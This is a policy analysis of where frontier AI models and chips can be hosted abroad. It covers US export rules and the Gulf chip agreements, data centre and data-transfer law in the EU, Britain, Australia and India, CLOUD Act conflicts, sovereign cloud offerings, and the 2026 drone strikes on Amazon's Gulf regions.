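The largest cloud companies would probably have applied to be "universal" validated end users. This status was open to companies from the United States and the 18 listed places. A single approval let them build almost anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries. They had to notify BIS 180 days before sending chips to a new location. If one company owned the chips and another ran them, both needed approval.

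BIS also controlled model weights for the first time. The new category covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, unless the best openly published model was at least as capable. As open models improved, older closed models would have dropped out of the category without any change to the rule. Approved companies could store controlled weights in the listed countries. In most other countries, they could do so only in a secure data centre that a company from the United States or a listed country owned or ran.

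In Anthropic's arrangement in India, for example, Amazon, as an American company, could have hosted a controlled Claude model, while an Indian cloud company would have faced a presumption of denial. Amazon would have needed permission to train such a model there, but not to fine-tune one using up to 25% as much computation as its original training. The rule didn't prohibit selling access to finished models.

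The security conditions were more specific than anything the developers promise in their public frameworks. Data centres had to meet requirements consistent with FedRAMP High, and an independent assessor had to confirm this every year. The core server areas couldn't have windows. Each site needed either round-the-clock patrols or a perimeter alarm system with a 15-minute response. Operators also had to prepare for someone seizing the chips, report their chips twice a year, and in some cases show how they would verify that chips hadn't left the country. The main security conditions were due to start in January 2026, eight months after companies had to comply with most of the rule.

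These conditions would have filled some gaps in the arrangements between developers and cloud partners. They would have bound Amazon directly as the owner of the machines, so Anthropic wouldn't have had to rely on a contract alone. But FedRAMP High doesn't test whether a site could stop a top state hacking team.

### Why using the full allowance meant at least four countries

In the rule (90 FR 4544), paragraph 6 of the guidelines for approved data centres limited where a universal validated end user could put its computing power. The company could place no more than 25% of its total outside the United States and the 18 listed places, and no more than 7% in any one country outside them. A company with American headquarters also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States.

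A provider that wanted to use its full 25% needed at least four countries, since 25 divided by 7 is about 3.6. If it owned the equivalent of a million H100s, its 25% would be 250,000. It could put 70,000 in each of India, Brazil and the UAE, but the remaining 40,000 of that 250,000 would have to go to a fourth country, such as Portugal. Another 250,000 could go to listed countries, and the other half million would stay in the United States.

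The caps didn't require providers to use the full allowance or to spread capacity among the listed countries, so an American provider could have put half of all its chips in Norway.

The caps also spread capacity across countries but not companies. A developer could rent capacity from one provider in India, Brazil, the UAE and Portugal and still depend on that provider's control plane in all four. Because the caps were percentages, the provider with the most chips at home could also build the most abroad, which favoured Amazon, Google and Microsoft over smaller companies.

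Nscale's orders from Microsoft, for example, total about 265,000 GPUs, excluding the Loughton site, and about 78,600 (30%) are for Portugal. Portugal's share would be far above the 7% cap even with the capacity for Anthropic in West Virginia included. Nscale would have needed a separate national approval for Portugal, with its own limits, or some other licence. Microsoft's own percentages wouldn't have helped, because the caps counted the chips a company owned.

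The caps had no practical effect. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, BIS told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule and said it would publish a replacement, according to an updated version of Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until the November 2026 rule removed most of it. Companies spent that time unsure which of its provisions still mattered, especially those that repeated older policy. The validated end-user scheme for data centres came from the separate 2024 rule, so it presumably survives in its earlier form.

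### The Gulf agreements

The Trump administration replaced general limits with negotiations between governments, and the Gulf became the main example. This approach began under President Biden with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company chaired by the UAE's national security adviser. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, which agreed to run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud. The companies signed a binding assurance agreement that they had worked out with the US and UAE governments.

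The New York Times reported that G42 promised to remove Chinese equipment from its operations. A month later, Reuters reported that G42 would have to check who was using Microsoft's technology and stop Chinese companies from using it to train models. Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London. Microsoft was also considering what it called a "vault within a vault", a separate area of the data centre for chips and model weights with its own limits on entry.

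Under this agreement, a private company enforces terms that serve American security policy. Microsoft knows the site better than a government inspector would, but it also makes money from G42 as an investor and supplier. Reporting a serious breach would put that business at risk, so the American government still needs its own reports and inspections.

President Trump visited the Gulf in May 2025 and announced much larger projects. The UAE and the United States planned a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which G42 would build and American companies would help operate. Reuters reported a preliminary understanding that the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. In Saudi Arabia, the state-owned company Humain said it would buy several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years, starting with 18,000.

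Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt part of the Abu Dhabi campus, followed later that month. G42 would build it, OpenAI and Oracle would operate it, and the first 200 megawatts would open in 2026. Under the diffusion rule's 7% cap, a provider could have owned a gigawatt of chips in the UAE only if it had more than 14 gigawatts worldwide, almost three times what Amazon has agreed to supply to Anthropic.

G42's reported share of the imports, 100,000 chips a year, would also have exceeded its limit under the old rule. If the chips are Blackwells, that is equivalent to about 250,000 H100s a year. Over three years, the total would be more than twice the 320,000 H100s that a national validated end user could have had in one country by 2027.

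Washington has licensed far fewer chips. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in November 2025 that the company had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the UAE under licences from the Biden administration. In September 2025 the Commerce Department licensed the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, which Microsoft planned to ship as newer GB300s. In peak computing performance, 60,400 A100s equal about 19,000 H100s or 7,500 GB300s.

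Later in November the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. It said both companies had to meet rigorous security and reporting requirements, but it didn't publish detailed terms that outsiders could compare with the diffusion rule's list.

| Stage | Project or recipient | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Announced, May 2025 | Campus in Abu Dhabi | 5 GW |
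| Announced, May 2025 | Stargate UAE, part of that campus | 1 GW, with 200 MW due in 2026 |
| Preliminary, May 2025 | All imports to the UAE | 500,000 chips a year |
| Licensed, September 2025 | Microsoft in the UAE | Equivalent of 60,400 A100s |
| Licensed, November 2025 | G42 | Up to 35,000 GB300s |
| Licensed, November 2025 | Humain | Up to 35,000 GB300s |
| In place by November 2025 | Microsoft in the UAE | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s |

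G42's licence covers 35,000 chips, which is 7% of the 500,000 in the preliminary understanding and about a third of G42's own yearly share. At 2.1 to 2.4 kilowatts each, these chips would use about 75–85 megawatts, less than half the capacity of Stargate UAE's first stage. Filling that stage would require further licences for G42, or chips that American companies import under their own licences.

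Microsoft's 21,500 is the only figure in the table for chips already in the country. The licences for G42 and Humain set maximums, and each company still has to buy, ship and install the chips.

Smith also wrote that Microsoft's chips in the UAE gave customers access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The model weights may still be elsewhere, because a Microsoft service in Abu Dhabi could forward requests to another country. But Anthropic's preference for building in democracies doesn't by itself keep Claude out of the Gulf, because a cloud partner can offer the model there.

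### Should the United States tie partners to its technology or hold chips back?

Supporters of the Gulf deals argue that countries with the money and electricity to build AI data centres will do so anyway. If Washington refuses, they say, these countries will buy from Huawei, giving China customers, influence and income to improve its chips. Approving the deals would let American companies run the sites, and the buyers would need American approval for each new generation of chips. BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announces a restriction but still gives the worldwide adoption of American technology as a goal.

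G42's promise to remove Chinese equipment is the best evidence for this view, because the United States could get it only while it had something to offer. The claim about Huawei was weaker when the administration made the deals. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, then head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and would deliver most or all of them inside China. On that estimate, Huawei couldn't have supplied one year of the UAE's planned imports. Its output may have grown since, so the threat could be more realistic for chips arriving in 2027 or 2028.

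Critics worry that the chips, or their computing power, will reach China. Smuggling has happened elsewhere. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips and had gone on to Malaysia. Smuggling chips out of a large campus run by a well-known American company would be difficult, because a modern rack holds 72 chips, weighs more than a tonne and would be obviously missing. Renting the chips to a Chinese company through a subsidiary would be easier to hide, and the November rule is meant to prevent this.

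Now that the United States will consider H200 sales to China, it makes little sense to refuse the UAE that chip because it might end up with a buyer who could be licensed directly. Diversion is still a serious concern for the GB300s going to the Gulf, because they are much more powerful than the H200.

Restricting Chinese customers does little to prevent the theft of model weights. The chairman of the company building Stargate UAE is also the UAE's national security adviser. A developer that put its best model there would need to protect it from a state with authority over the building and many of its workers. An American operator helps, but it would still be exposed to local court orders and unofficial threats.

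The United States and the Gulf can also become dependent on each other. While the Gulf is waiting for chips, the United States can refuse to send them. Once OpenAI serves customers from a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi, cutting off the site would hurt an American company too, so a threat to do so would be less credible. The host would control the site's power, land and permits. The strikes on Gulf data centres added a physical risk that licence conditions cannot remove.

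The diffusion rule dealt with this by limiting how much AI computing capacity any provider could have in one country. The current system has no such cap, so the amount depends on how many licences each administration grants. That lets officials respond to a partner's behaviour, but a developer planning a ten-year site can't know what the next administration will allow.

The case for the deals is strongest where an American company owns and runs the chips, keeps the right to remove them and reports on its customers. It is weaker for chips that G42 or Humain owns outright, because the United States must then rely on promises, inspections and its power to refuse later orders. BIS has licensed both kinds of arrangement.

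### The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 article in the legal publication Lawfare, describes the result as a licensing system in practice, although the government's official framework for reviewing new models is voluntary.

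The order is hard to reconcile with BIS's old position on remote access. If using software on an American server isn't an export, export controls should hardly apply to customers who only send questions to a model. They would apply more naturally to copies of the weights in foreign data centres, or to foreign employees in the United States, because American law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner as an export. A developer that couldn't separate those uses quickly might have to withdraw the whole model.

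BIS had at least two possible legal bases for the June order. One was the diffusion rule's category for model weights, which was still in the regulations in June, although BIS had said it wouldn't enforce the rule. Another was its power to tell a company by letter that a particular item now needs a licence, which it used in 2022 to stop Nvidia from selling A100s and H100s to China. The category for weights no longer exists, so if the June order relied on it, BIS would need a different legal basis to issue another, whereas it can still send letters.

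For a developer with models abroad, an order like this can remove a model from every site at once, while a delayed chip licence affects only one shipment or site. The order applies even where the chips are legal, the data centre is open and the cloud partner has done nothing wrong. Spreading the model over Amazon, Google and Microsoft wouldn't help, because all three would have to stop serving it. Moving it to Nscale's machines in Norway probably wouldn't help either, because American controls can still apply to American technology after it leaves the United States.

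Developers can prepare by keeping an older model ready in each region. A German bank that has to process its data in Europe could then switch to that model instead of sending the data elsewhere or losing the service. The developer would need to reserve memory and chips for the older model or have a plan for loading it quickly, and the bank would have to test its software with both models. This works only if the order applies only to newer models, as it did in June.

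Foreign governments may worry more about the precedent than about the 19 days. A country can lose access to the model because of a US government decision, even if it hosts the data centre, supplies the power and requires its citizens' data to stay within its borders.

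## What do host countries require, and whose law prevails?

A company that runs AI models in Frankfurt, London, Sydney or Mumbai must follow the host country's rules on security, data, land and power. If the company is American, it must also obey American courts, wherever its machines are. The EU, Australia and India already regulate cloud providers and data centres. Britain regulates cloud providers lightly but is close to passing a stricter law that also covers data centres. None of these rules cancels an American court order, so a provider can face incompatible demands from two governments.

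| December 2026 | EU | Britain | Australia | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security duties | In force, though some states were late | Light duties for cloud providers. A bill would add data centres | In force for sites that serve government or critical industries | In force, mainly for record-keeping and reporting |
| First report of a serious incident | 24 hours | 24 hours under the bill | 12 hours if it badly affects service, otherwise 72 | 6 hours |
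| Foreign-investment review | Each member state decides | In force | In force, and often compulsory | Mainly for investors from neighbouring countries |
| Sending personal data abroad | Restricted | Restricted | Allowed, but the sender stays responsible | Allowed unless the government blocks it. Most of the law starts in May 2027 |
| Power and water | Yearly reporting in force | Voluntary tests since October 2026 | Limits planned from 2027 | Mostly state rules |

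### Security duties and incident reports

The EU's main security law for data centres is NIS2, a directive on networks and information systems. It requires cloud and data centre companies to meet minimum security standards, register with the authorities and report incidents, as Skadden's *European Commission Announces Potential NIS2 Cybersecurity Reform With Implementation Well Underway* (2026) explains. A company must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a serious incident, a fuller report within 72 hours, and a final report a month after the fuller one. Fines can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

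NIS2 takes effect through national laws, which member states had to pass by 17 October 2024. Six weeks after the deadline, the European Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 states, according to *The transposition of the NIS 2 Directive*. Austria's law didn't take effect until 1 October 2026, according to Fieldfisher's *NIS2 across the EU* (2026). A cloud company generally answers to the country where it has its main EU establishment, so the regulator for a site in Frankfurt may be in Dublin or Luxembourg. A delay in passing the law there can affect the company's duties across the EU.

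The Commission proposed changes to NIS2 in January 2026. It wants a political agreement by early 2027, and member states would then have a year to change their own laws, according to McDermott's *New EU cybersecurity package* (2026).

British law has no minimum security requirements specifically for data centres. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would cover sites with at least 1 megawatt of IT load, or 10 megawatts if the owner uses the site only for its own needs, according to the UK government's policy paper *Data centres*, updated in March 2026. One megawatt runs about 700 of Nvidia's H100s, so any site a frontier developer rents would almost certainly be covered. The communications regulator, Ofcom, would supervise data centres, which would also have to report near misses.

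The House of Lords is due to consider the latest amendments to the bill on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Even after the bill becomes law, the data centre duties won't start until ministers pass secondary legislation.

The bill would require a provider, after sending its full report on an incident, to identify and notify the customers the incident has probably harmed. Developers now have to negotiate for this notice. If someone broke into a British site that held Claude's weights, Anthropic would have a legal right to be told, whatever its contract with the operator said.

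Ministers have kept adding to the bill. In August they floated a ban on essential services buying from risky vendors (Woollacott, 2026, *UK gov floats new essential services measures*). In October they added a clause about AI. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the clause is meant to help the government understand AI security incidents and prevent repeats. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes what appears to be the same clause as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. If Smith is right, Britain could inspect Anthropic over a model that runs entirely in Texas.

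Under Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, whether a data centre or cloud service counts as critical depends mostly on its customers. It counts if it handles data for government, or important business data for another critical operator such as a bank or hospital. The operator must then register, keep a written risk management programme and report incidents. The planned Queensland campus could come under the Act because of the customers Anthropic serves from it. In a serious attack, the government can direct the operator's response and, as a last resort, have its own cyber agency intervene in the operator's systems. A developer with model weights on those systems would want to know in advance how such an intervention would work.

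India has the shortest deadline for reporting incidents. Since 2022, its computer emergency agency, CERT-In, has required cloud providers, data centres and other companies to report incidents, including attacks on AI systems, within six hours. Companies must also keep system logs for 180 days, and cloud and data centre operators must keep customer records for five years.

A thief may copy model weights without interrupting the service, so rules that cover only outages would miss the theft. The EU's detailed rules for cloud providers also cover suspected malicious breaches of confidentiality, and Australia's Act covers harm to confidentiality. The British bill would cover significant security incidents that cause no immediate disruption. But the time limit for a first report starts only when the company becomes aware of the incident, which could be months after the theft.

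### Foreign ownership

A developer that rents machines in an existing cloud region usually avoids foreign-investment review because nobody is buying a company or land. Leasing a new campus is more likely to need approval. Anthropic's Queensland lease therefore needs clearance in Australia, while its use of Amazon's machines in India could begin without an investment review of its own. The Australian Treasurer makes the decision with advice from the Foreign Investment Review Board, and can set conditions such as limits on who may access data.

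In Britain, the National Security and Investment Act requires buyers to notify the government before taking large stakes in companies in 17 sensitive sectors, which include AI and data infrastructure. Ministers can also review purchases of assets, including land, for up to five years after the deal. In the EU, member states decide which investments to allow and share information with one another and the Commission. EU negotiators agreed in December 2025 to make investment screening compulsory in every member state for the most sensitive sectors.

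India generally allows full foreign ownership of data centres without prior approval. Its main restriction applies to investors from countries that share a land border with it, including China.

### Power and water

An EU data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power must report its energy and water use every year. Sites above 1 megawatt must also reuse their waste heat unless that is technically or economically unfeasible. Individual countries can set stricter rules.

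Britain relies more on incentives. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) sets tests that developers of "strategic" sites must meet to get extra government help. Developers must pay for the energy costs they create, publish yearly figures for energy and water, and design new buildings to use no more than 1.3 times the power of their IT equipment. Epoch AI's usual multiplier for cooling and losses is 1.4, so a typical design could fail that test, although the multiplier may describe peak use rather than a yearly average.

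Sites that pass get faster access to the grid, according to *Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026). "Exceptionally strategic" sites could run on their own generators, such as gas turbines, while they wait for a grid connection. For a site like Loughton, which won't have enough power until the 2030s, that could matter more than any subsidy. The government estimates that Britain needs about 6 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2030 and has about 2 gigawatts now.

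Water supply can also determine where a data centre is built. Britain's AI Growth Zones are areas meant for very large data centres. According to *Data Centres* (Narayan, 2025), applicants for these zones need written confirmation from the water company that it can supply enough water for at least 500 megawatts of AI infrastructure.

Kanchwala reported that Australia has promised to restrict data centres' use of resources from 2027 after local opposition over land, water and electricity. The first part of the Queensland campus is due to open that year. Its closed-loop, air-cooled design should limit water use, but Anthropic signed the lease before the restrictions began, so later rules could still change the cost or the timetable.

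India has no single national limit for data centres. State governments control much of the land, power and water, and many of them compete for investment by offering cheap land or tax breaks. A partner expanding from Mumbai to Chennai or Hyderabad may therefore face different state conditions, although the same national data law applies.

### When must data stay in the country?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't generally require personal data to stay in Europe. A company can send data abroad if the European Commission considers the destination's protection adequate, or if the company adds safeguards such as approved contract terms. A 2023 Commission decision covers American companies that commit to certain privacy rules. Many German companies can therefore lawfully send questions to a model in Texas. Britain kept similar rules after leaving the EU.

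Some narrower laws do depend on location. German tax law, for example, lets a company keep its electronic accounts in another EU country without permission, but requires the tax authority's approval to keep them outside the EU (Cornelißen 2026, *EU-Region für Claude*). A company that fails to report the location can be fined €2,500 to €250,000. An AI system that processes invoices and stores the results as accounting records could come under this rule, while a coding assistant normally wouldn't.

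Customers can get European processing for Claude through Amazon, but not directly from Anthropic. In August 2026 Anthropic's own service let them restrict processing to the United States, for 10% more, or leave the location open. Amazon offered EU-wide routing and, in some places, processing in a single region. Cornelißen lists Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 as available for single-region processing in Ireland and Stockholm, and only the older Sonnet 4.6 in London. No Claude model could be restricted to Frankfurt, Paris or Zurich. The list covers capacity already in operation and is more specific than Anthropic's announcements of its European expansion.

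Australia's Privacy Act lets companies send personal data abroad, but the sender usually remains responsible if the foreign recipient mishandles it. Stricter rules apply to some data, such as records in the national My Health Record system, which generally have to stay in Australia.

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 allows personal data to be sent abroad, except to countries the government restricts. Rules published in November 2025 also let the government require the most significant data handlers to keep specified data in India. The rules delay most of the Act's duties until May 2027, so Indian companies that asked Anthropic for local processing in 2026 were preparing for future obligations. Payment companies have a firmer reason to want local storage, because the central bank has required them since 2018 to store payment data only in India.

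### An American order for data in Europe

Suppose a German engineering company keeps its documents and its conversations with Claude in an Amazon cloud region in Ireland. American investigators suspect one of its employees of bribery and want to read this material.

The investigators ask an American judge for a warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that the files contain evidence of a crime. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, Amazon has to disclose files in its "possession, custody, or control" (quoted in Cornelißen), wherever they are stored. Congress passed the law while Microsoft was contesting a warrant for emails stored in Dublin. Microsoft had won in the appeals court, but the new law ended the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

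Article 48 of the GDPR doesn't let Amazon hand over personal data merely because a foreign court has ordered it to. The order must rest on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty, or Amazon must have another ground under the GDPR for the transfer. The 2023 decision on commercial transfers isn't such an agreement. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, also requires cloud providers to guard against unlawful foreign government access to non-personal data, such as the company's engineering drawings.

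Amazon can respond in several ways before it has to choose between the two laws. It can ask the investigators to get the files directly from the German company, as American guidance recommends for business customers when this wouldn't harm the investigation. It can urge them to send the request through the legal assistance treaty, so that European authorities collect the evidence under their own law, though that can take many months. It can also ask the judge to narrow or cancel the warrant because it conflicts with European law.

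The CLOUD Act provides a specific procedure for such a challenge only when the customer is a foreigner living outside the United States and the foreign country has a data-access agreement with the American government. Britain has had an agreement since 2022 and Australia since 2024, while the EU has been negotiating one since 2019 and India has none. In the German example, Amazon would have to rely on an older principle that lets American judges weigh a foreign country's interests, and its challenge could fail.

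If the challenge fails and Amazon has no valid European ground for the transfer, it must break one law or the other. It could be held in contempt of an American court if it refuses, or fined up to 4% of its worldwide turnover in Europe if it complies. Neither law formally prevails, because no court has authority over both jurisdictions. In practice an American company will probably obey the American court and defend itself in Europe later, because the American court can act quickly against its headquarters, executives and assets.

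Such cases seem to have been rare so far for business customers. Amazon has said that it hasn't disclosed any enterprise or government content stored outside the United States to the US government since it began reporting that figure in 2020. A court could still order such a disclosure in the future.

### How customer-held keys change the result

If Amazon holds the key to the German company's files, it can decrypt them and give investigators readable documents. If the German company encrypts the files itself and keeps the key outside Amazon's systems, Amazon can hand over only encrypted data. The CLOUD Act doesn't give investigators a new power to make a provider decrypt data when it lacks the key.

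The investigators would then need the key from the German company. They could ask German authorities for help, or apply to an American court if the company has enough business in the United States. Encryption therefore makes it much harder to get the files without the customer's knowledge, but some courts could still obtain them.

This works well for stored files and less well for AI. Claude can't answer an encrypted question, so the machine running Claude has to decrypt the text to process it.

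| Situation | What the cloud provider could disclose |
|---|---|
| Stored files, and the provider has the key | Readable files |
| Stored files, and only the customer has the key | Encrypted files |
| A question that Claude is answering | Readable text, unless confidential computing keeps the provider out |
| An old question that nobody saved | No text, though billing and connection records may remain |

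For inference, a promise not to save questions and answers may therefore protect customers more than holding the key to their stored files. If Anthropic holds the key, it can protect the model weights from Amazon's staff, but it gives the German company little protection from an American court, because Anthropic is also an American company.

### Where data are and who commands the operator

Data residency concerns only where data is stored, whereas sovereignty here concerns who can order the company running the machines to, for example, disclose data or stop a service. Cornelißen notes that using an EU region changes where the data is stored but leaves the provider under American jurisdiction.

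The host country also has power over the operator. Britain, Australia and India have laws that can require companies to help investigators access communications. In Finland, a government proposal would require data centre companies to assist military intelligence, according to Fieldfisher. A developer that moves data out of the United States therefore often exposes it to orders from a second government.

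| Arrangement | Where the work happens | Governments that could give orders |
|---|---|---|
| Claude through Anthropic, restricted to the US | United States | United States |
| Claude through Amazon's EU routing | EU | United States and EU countries |
| Claude through Amazon in India | India | United States and India |
| Microsoft's planned use of Nscale at Narvik | Norway | Norway, Britain and the United States |
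| An open model on a purely European company's machines | EU | EU countries |

The CLOUD Act applies to providers under American jurisdiction, wherever they have their headquarters. Nscale is British, but its planned sites in Texas and West Virginia probably give American courts jurisdiction over it. A European partner therefore offers the most protection from the Act if it has little or no business in the United States, which rules out some of the partners big enough to serve a frontier developer.

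Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how often local data centres have foreign operators. In 2024 they searched 193 countries using the AI search tool Perplexity and found 775 projects in 123 of them, worth about $360 billion in total. The projects include existing and planned data centres, supercomputers and clouds. The researchers manually checked the information in the dataset, and counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services there. They used investment as a rough measure of computing capacity because the number of chips wasn't public for most projects.

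| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese, including sites in China | 8% | 5% |
| Domestic company in another country | 10% | 11% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | Almost none |
| None identified | 53% | 36% |

The American share of investment in projects described as having AI uses was 56%. Companies from the host country operated only a small part of the total, which supports the paper's conclusion that building locally doesn't guarantee sovereignty. A government can provide the land and electricity and still have less influence over the operator than the US government does.

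The exact figures are less certain than that conclusion. The operator is unknown for more than a third of the investment. If the unknown operators resemble the known ones, the American share would be about 75%, but if they are mostly local companies, it would stay near 48%. The search question also included "sovereign compute projects" and partnerships with large companies, which probably made well-publicised deals with firms such as Microsoft easier to find than ordinary local data centres. Data collection ended before Anthropic, OpenAI and Nscale announced most of their foreign projects.

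Richardson and colleagues also estimate that the United States could claim jurisdiction over about 76% of the world's computing capacity. They add the 54% located in the United States to American companies' 48% share of the remaining 46%. The same method gives about 89% for AI computing if almost three-quarters of advanced AI clusters are in the United States, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated, and American companies run 56% of the rest. Both totals describe possible legal claims. Actual control would also depend on whether companies comply and how other governments respond.

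### What "sovereign cloud" offers

American cloud companies sell "sovereign" services to customers who worry about this. Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Germany in January 2026. Amazon promises that the cloud has separate machines and software from its other regions, is staffed by people who live in the EU, is run by a German company, and can keep running if it loses its connection to the rest of Amazon. Microsoft offers a service in which European staff approve and monitor remote access by engineers outside Europe.

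Separate systems can keep an error in Virginia from spreading to Germany, and local staff can refuse an improper request from a colleague abroad. But Amazon still owns the German company, so an American court could order Amazon to obtain data that it legally or practically controls. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive, Anton Carniaux, told a French Senate inquiry that he couldn't guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without French approval, though he said this had never happened.

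The cloud companies reply that they challenge improper orders, that customers can hold their own keys and that their record on disclosure is very good. These answers are reasonable for a manufacturer worried about a rare criminal investigation, but less convincing for a ministry worried about a serious dispute with Washington, because past restraint is weak evidence of what an American government would do in such a dispute.

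Another kind of cloud service uses an American provider's technology but belongs to a local company. In France, S3NS, which the defence group Thales controls, runs a cloud on Google's technology, and Bleu, owned by Orange and Capgemini, runs one on Microsoft's. American courts have a weaker claim over a French company than over an American one, and French staff control the machines. But the French operators still need software updates from Google or Microsoft, so a long interruption could leave them with an ageing and less secure system.

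The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on 3 June, would turn these differences into four levels for cloud services bought by public bodies. The European Parliament and member states still have to agree on it before it becomes law, and lawmakers were pushing in November to reduce dependence on foreign providers, as Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported.

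At level 1, a provider must have an EU establishment, keep customer data in the EU and meet basic security rules, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*. Level 2 adds safeguards against foreign influence. Level 3 generally excludes providers under foreign control, but the Commission could make exceptions for approved countries. Level 4 allows no exceptions and also bars foreign companies from effectively controlling the software's development, according to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026). Amazon's German service would probably qualify only up to level 2. S3NS might qualify for level 3, but Google's role in developing its software would be a problem at level 4.

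The proposal has critics on both sides. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, Irion (2026) argues that it would mostly preserve the current market. About 70% of public-sector activity would need only level 1, and level 2 would still allow "sovereign" deals with the large American cloud companies. The proposal's assessment also leaves out hardware. This is a large omission for AI because Richardson and colleagues found American-designed GPUs in every AI project for which they had chip information.

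Peters (2026), in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, presents the opposite view on behalf of CCIA, a technology trade association whose members include Amazon and Google. CCIA has a commercial interest, but its complaint about discrimination has some basis, because levels 3 and 4 can exclude a provider for its ownership even if its security is excellent. Whether that is unfair depends on the risk a government wants to avoid. Ownership is a poor guide to whether a site can keep hackers out, but it matters a great deal if the government is worried that a foreign government could give the provider orders.

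Britain has been less willing to legislate on this. In June 2026 the House of Commons voted 255 to 77 against requiring a national digital sovereignty strategy, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

Even a cloud that meets Europe's strictest level wouldn't give a customer control over an American model running on it. The American order against Anthropic's models took effect nine days after the Commission published its proposal. Mondaq's *EU's data sovereignty response to US AI bans* treats the sudden suspension as a demonstration of the dependence European officials had been warning about. To keep working through such an order, a customer needs a fallback model that no American company can withdraw, such as an open model already stored on its own or its partner's machines.

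## What happens when a site or a shared cloud system fails?

When a fire, flood or attack disables one data centre, a developer can often serve its customers from another, but a fault in software that many sites share can disable the backup too. Amazon has had both kinds of failure. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three of its facilities in the Gulf. In October 2025 a software error disrupted its most popular region, Northern Virginia, for more than 14 hours and briefly affected some customers in every other region.

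### The drone strikes of March 2026

Amazon divides each cloud region into availability zones, separate data centres that should be able to fail one at a time. Its UAE region had three. AWS's status log (2026) shows two waves of failures about 17 hours apart, although most accounts date the strikes to 1 March.

At about 12:30 UTC on 1 March, objects struck a data centre in one of AWS's UAE zones and started a fire. The fire department cut the power, including the backup generators. At 05:56 UTC the next day, AWS reported a fault in a Bahrain zone. Three minutes later it reported a problem in the UAE, which turned out to be the loss of a second zone there. These later failures are usually dated 1 March, possibly because it was still that evening in Seattle, where Amazon has its headquarters.

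AWS later confirmed that drones had hit two UAE facilities directly and that another had struck near its facility in Bahrain. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* cites internal reports that one site lost 14 racks of servers, that fire suppression systems caused flooding and that the cooling failed. Fourteen racks are a small part of a large data centre, so the loss of power and cooling probably stopped more machines than the explosions did.

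The two UAE zones were lost 17 hours apart, although TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* describes the losses as simultaneous. That gap shows what Amazon's design could and couldn't handle. Amazon built its storage service, S3, to survive the loss of one zone, and it kept working normally after the first strike. According to AWS, customers who already ran their applications in several zones weren't affected either. Others rushed to start replacement machines in the two remaining zones, where some types of machine became hard to get. For about 13 hours, customers also couldn't detach public internet addresses from failed machines and attach them to new ones.

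After the second zone failed, most attempts to read or write S3 data failed, and customers couldn't start new machines anywhere in the region.

| What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|
| Amazon's web console for the UAE region | About a day |
| Starting new machines in the UAE | Blocked on 2 March and still limited on 3 March, when detailed public updates ended |
| Bedrock, Amazon's service for AI models, in both regions | Still listed as disrupted in mid-November |
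| The Bahrain region as a whole | Unavailable since April |
| Digital services at Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank | 48 hours, cause not stated |

ADCB may not belong in this table, because The National's *ADCB restores digital banking services after 48-hour disruption* (2026) found it unclear whether the fire at Amazon's site caused the bank's disruption. But the wider effect on consumers is well established. Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) lists outages in banking, payments and delivery apps across the region.

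### How customers moved, and what Amazon changed

Careem, a Dubai company that runs a ride-hailing and delivery app, moved to other AWS regions overnight, according to Tech Newsday. In *AWS* (2026), the data company Snowflake advised customers who already kept copies elsewhere to switch to them. The software company Kong tried to move the affected services to other zones in the Bahrain region, but its *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026) reports that critical AWS services weren't responding there. Bahrain would also have been a poor backup for the UAE because it was in range of the same drones.

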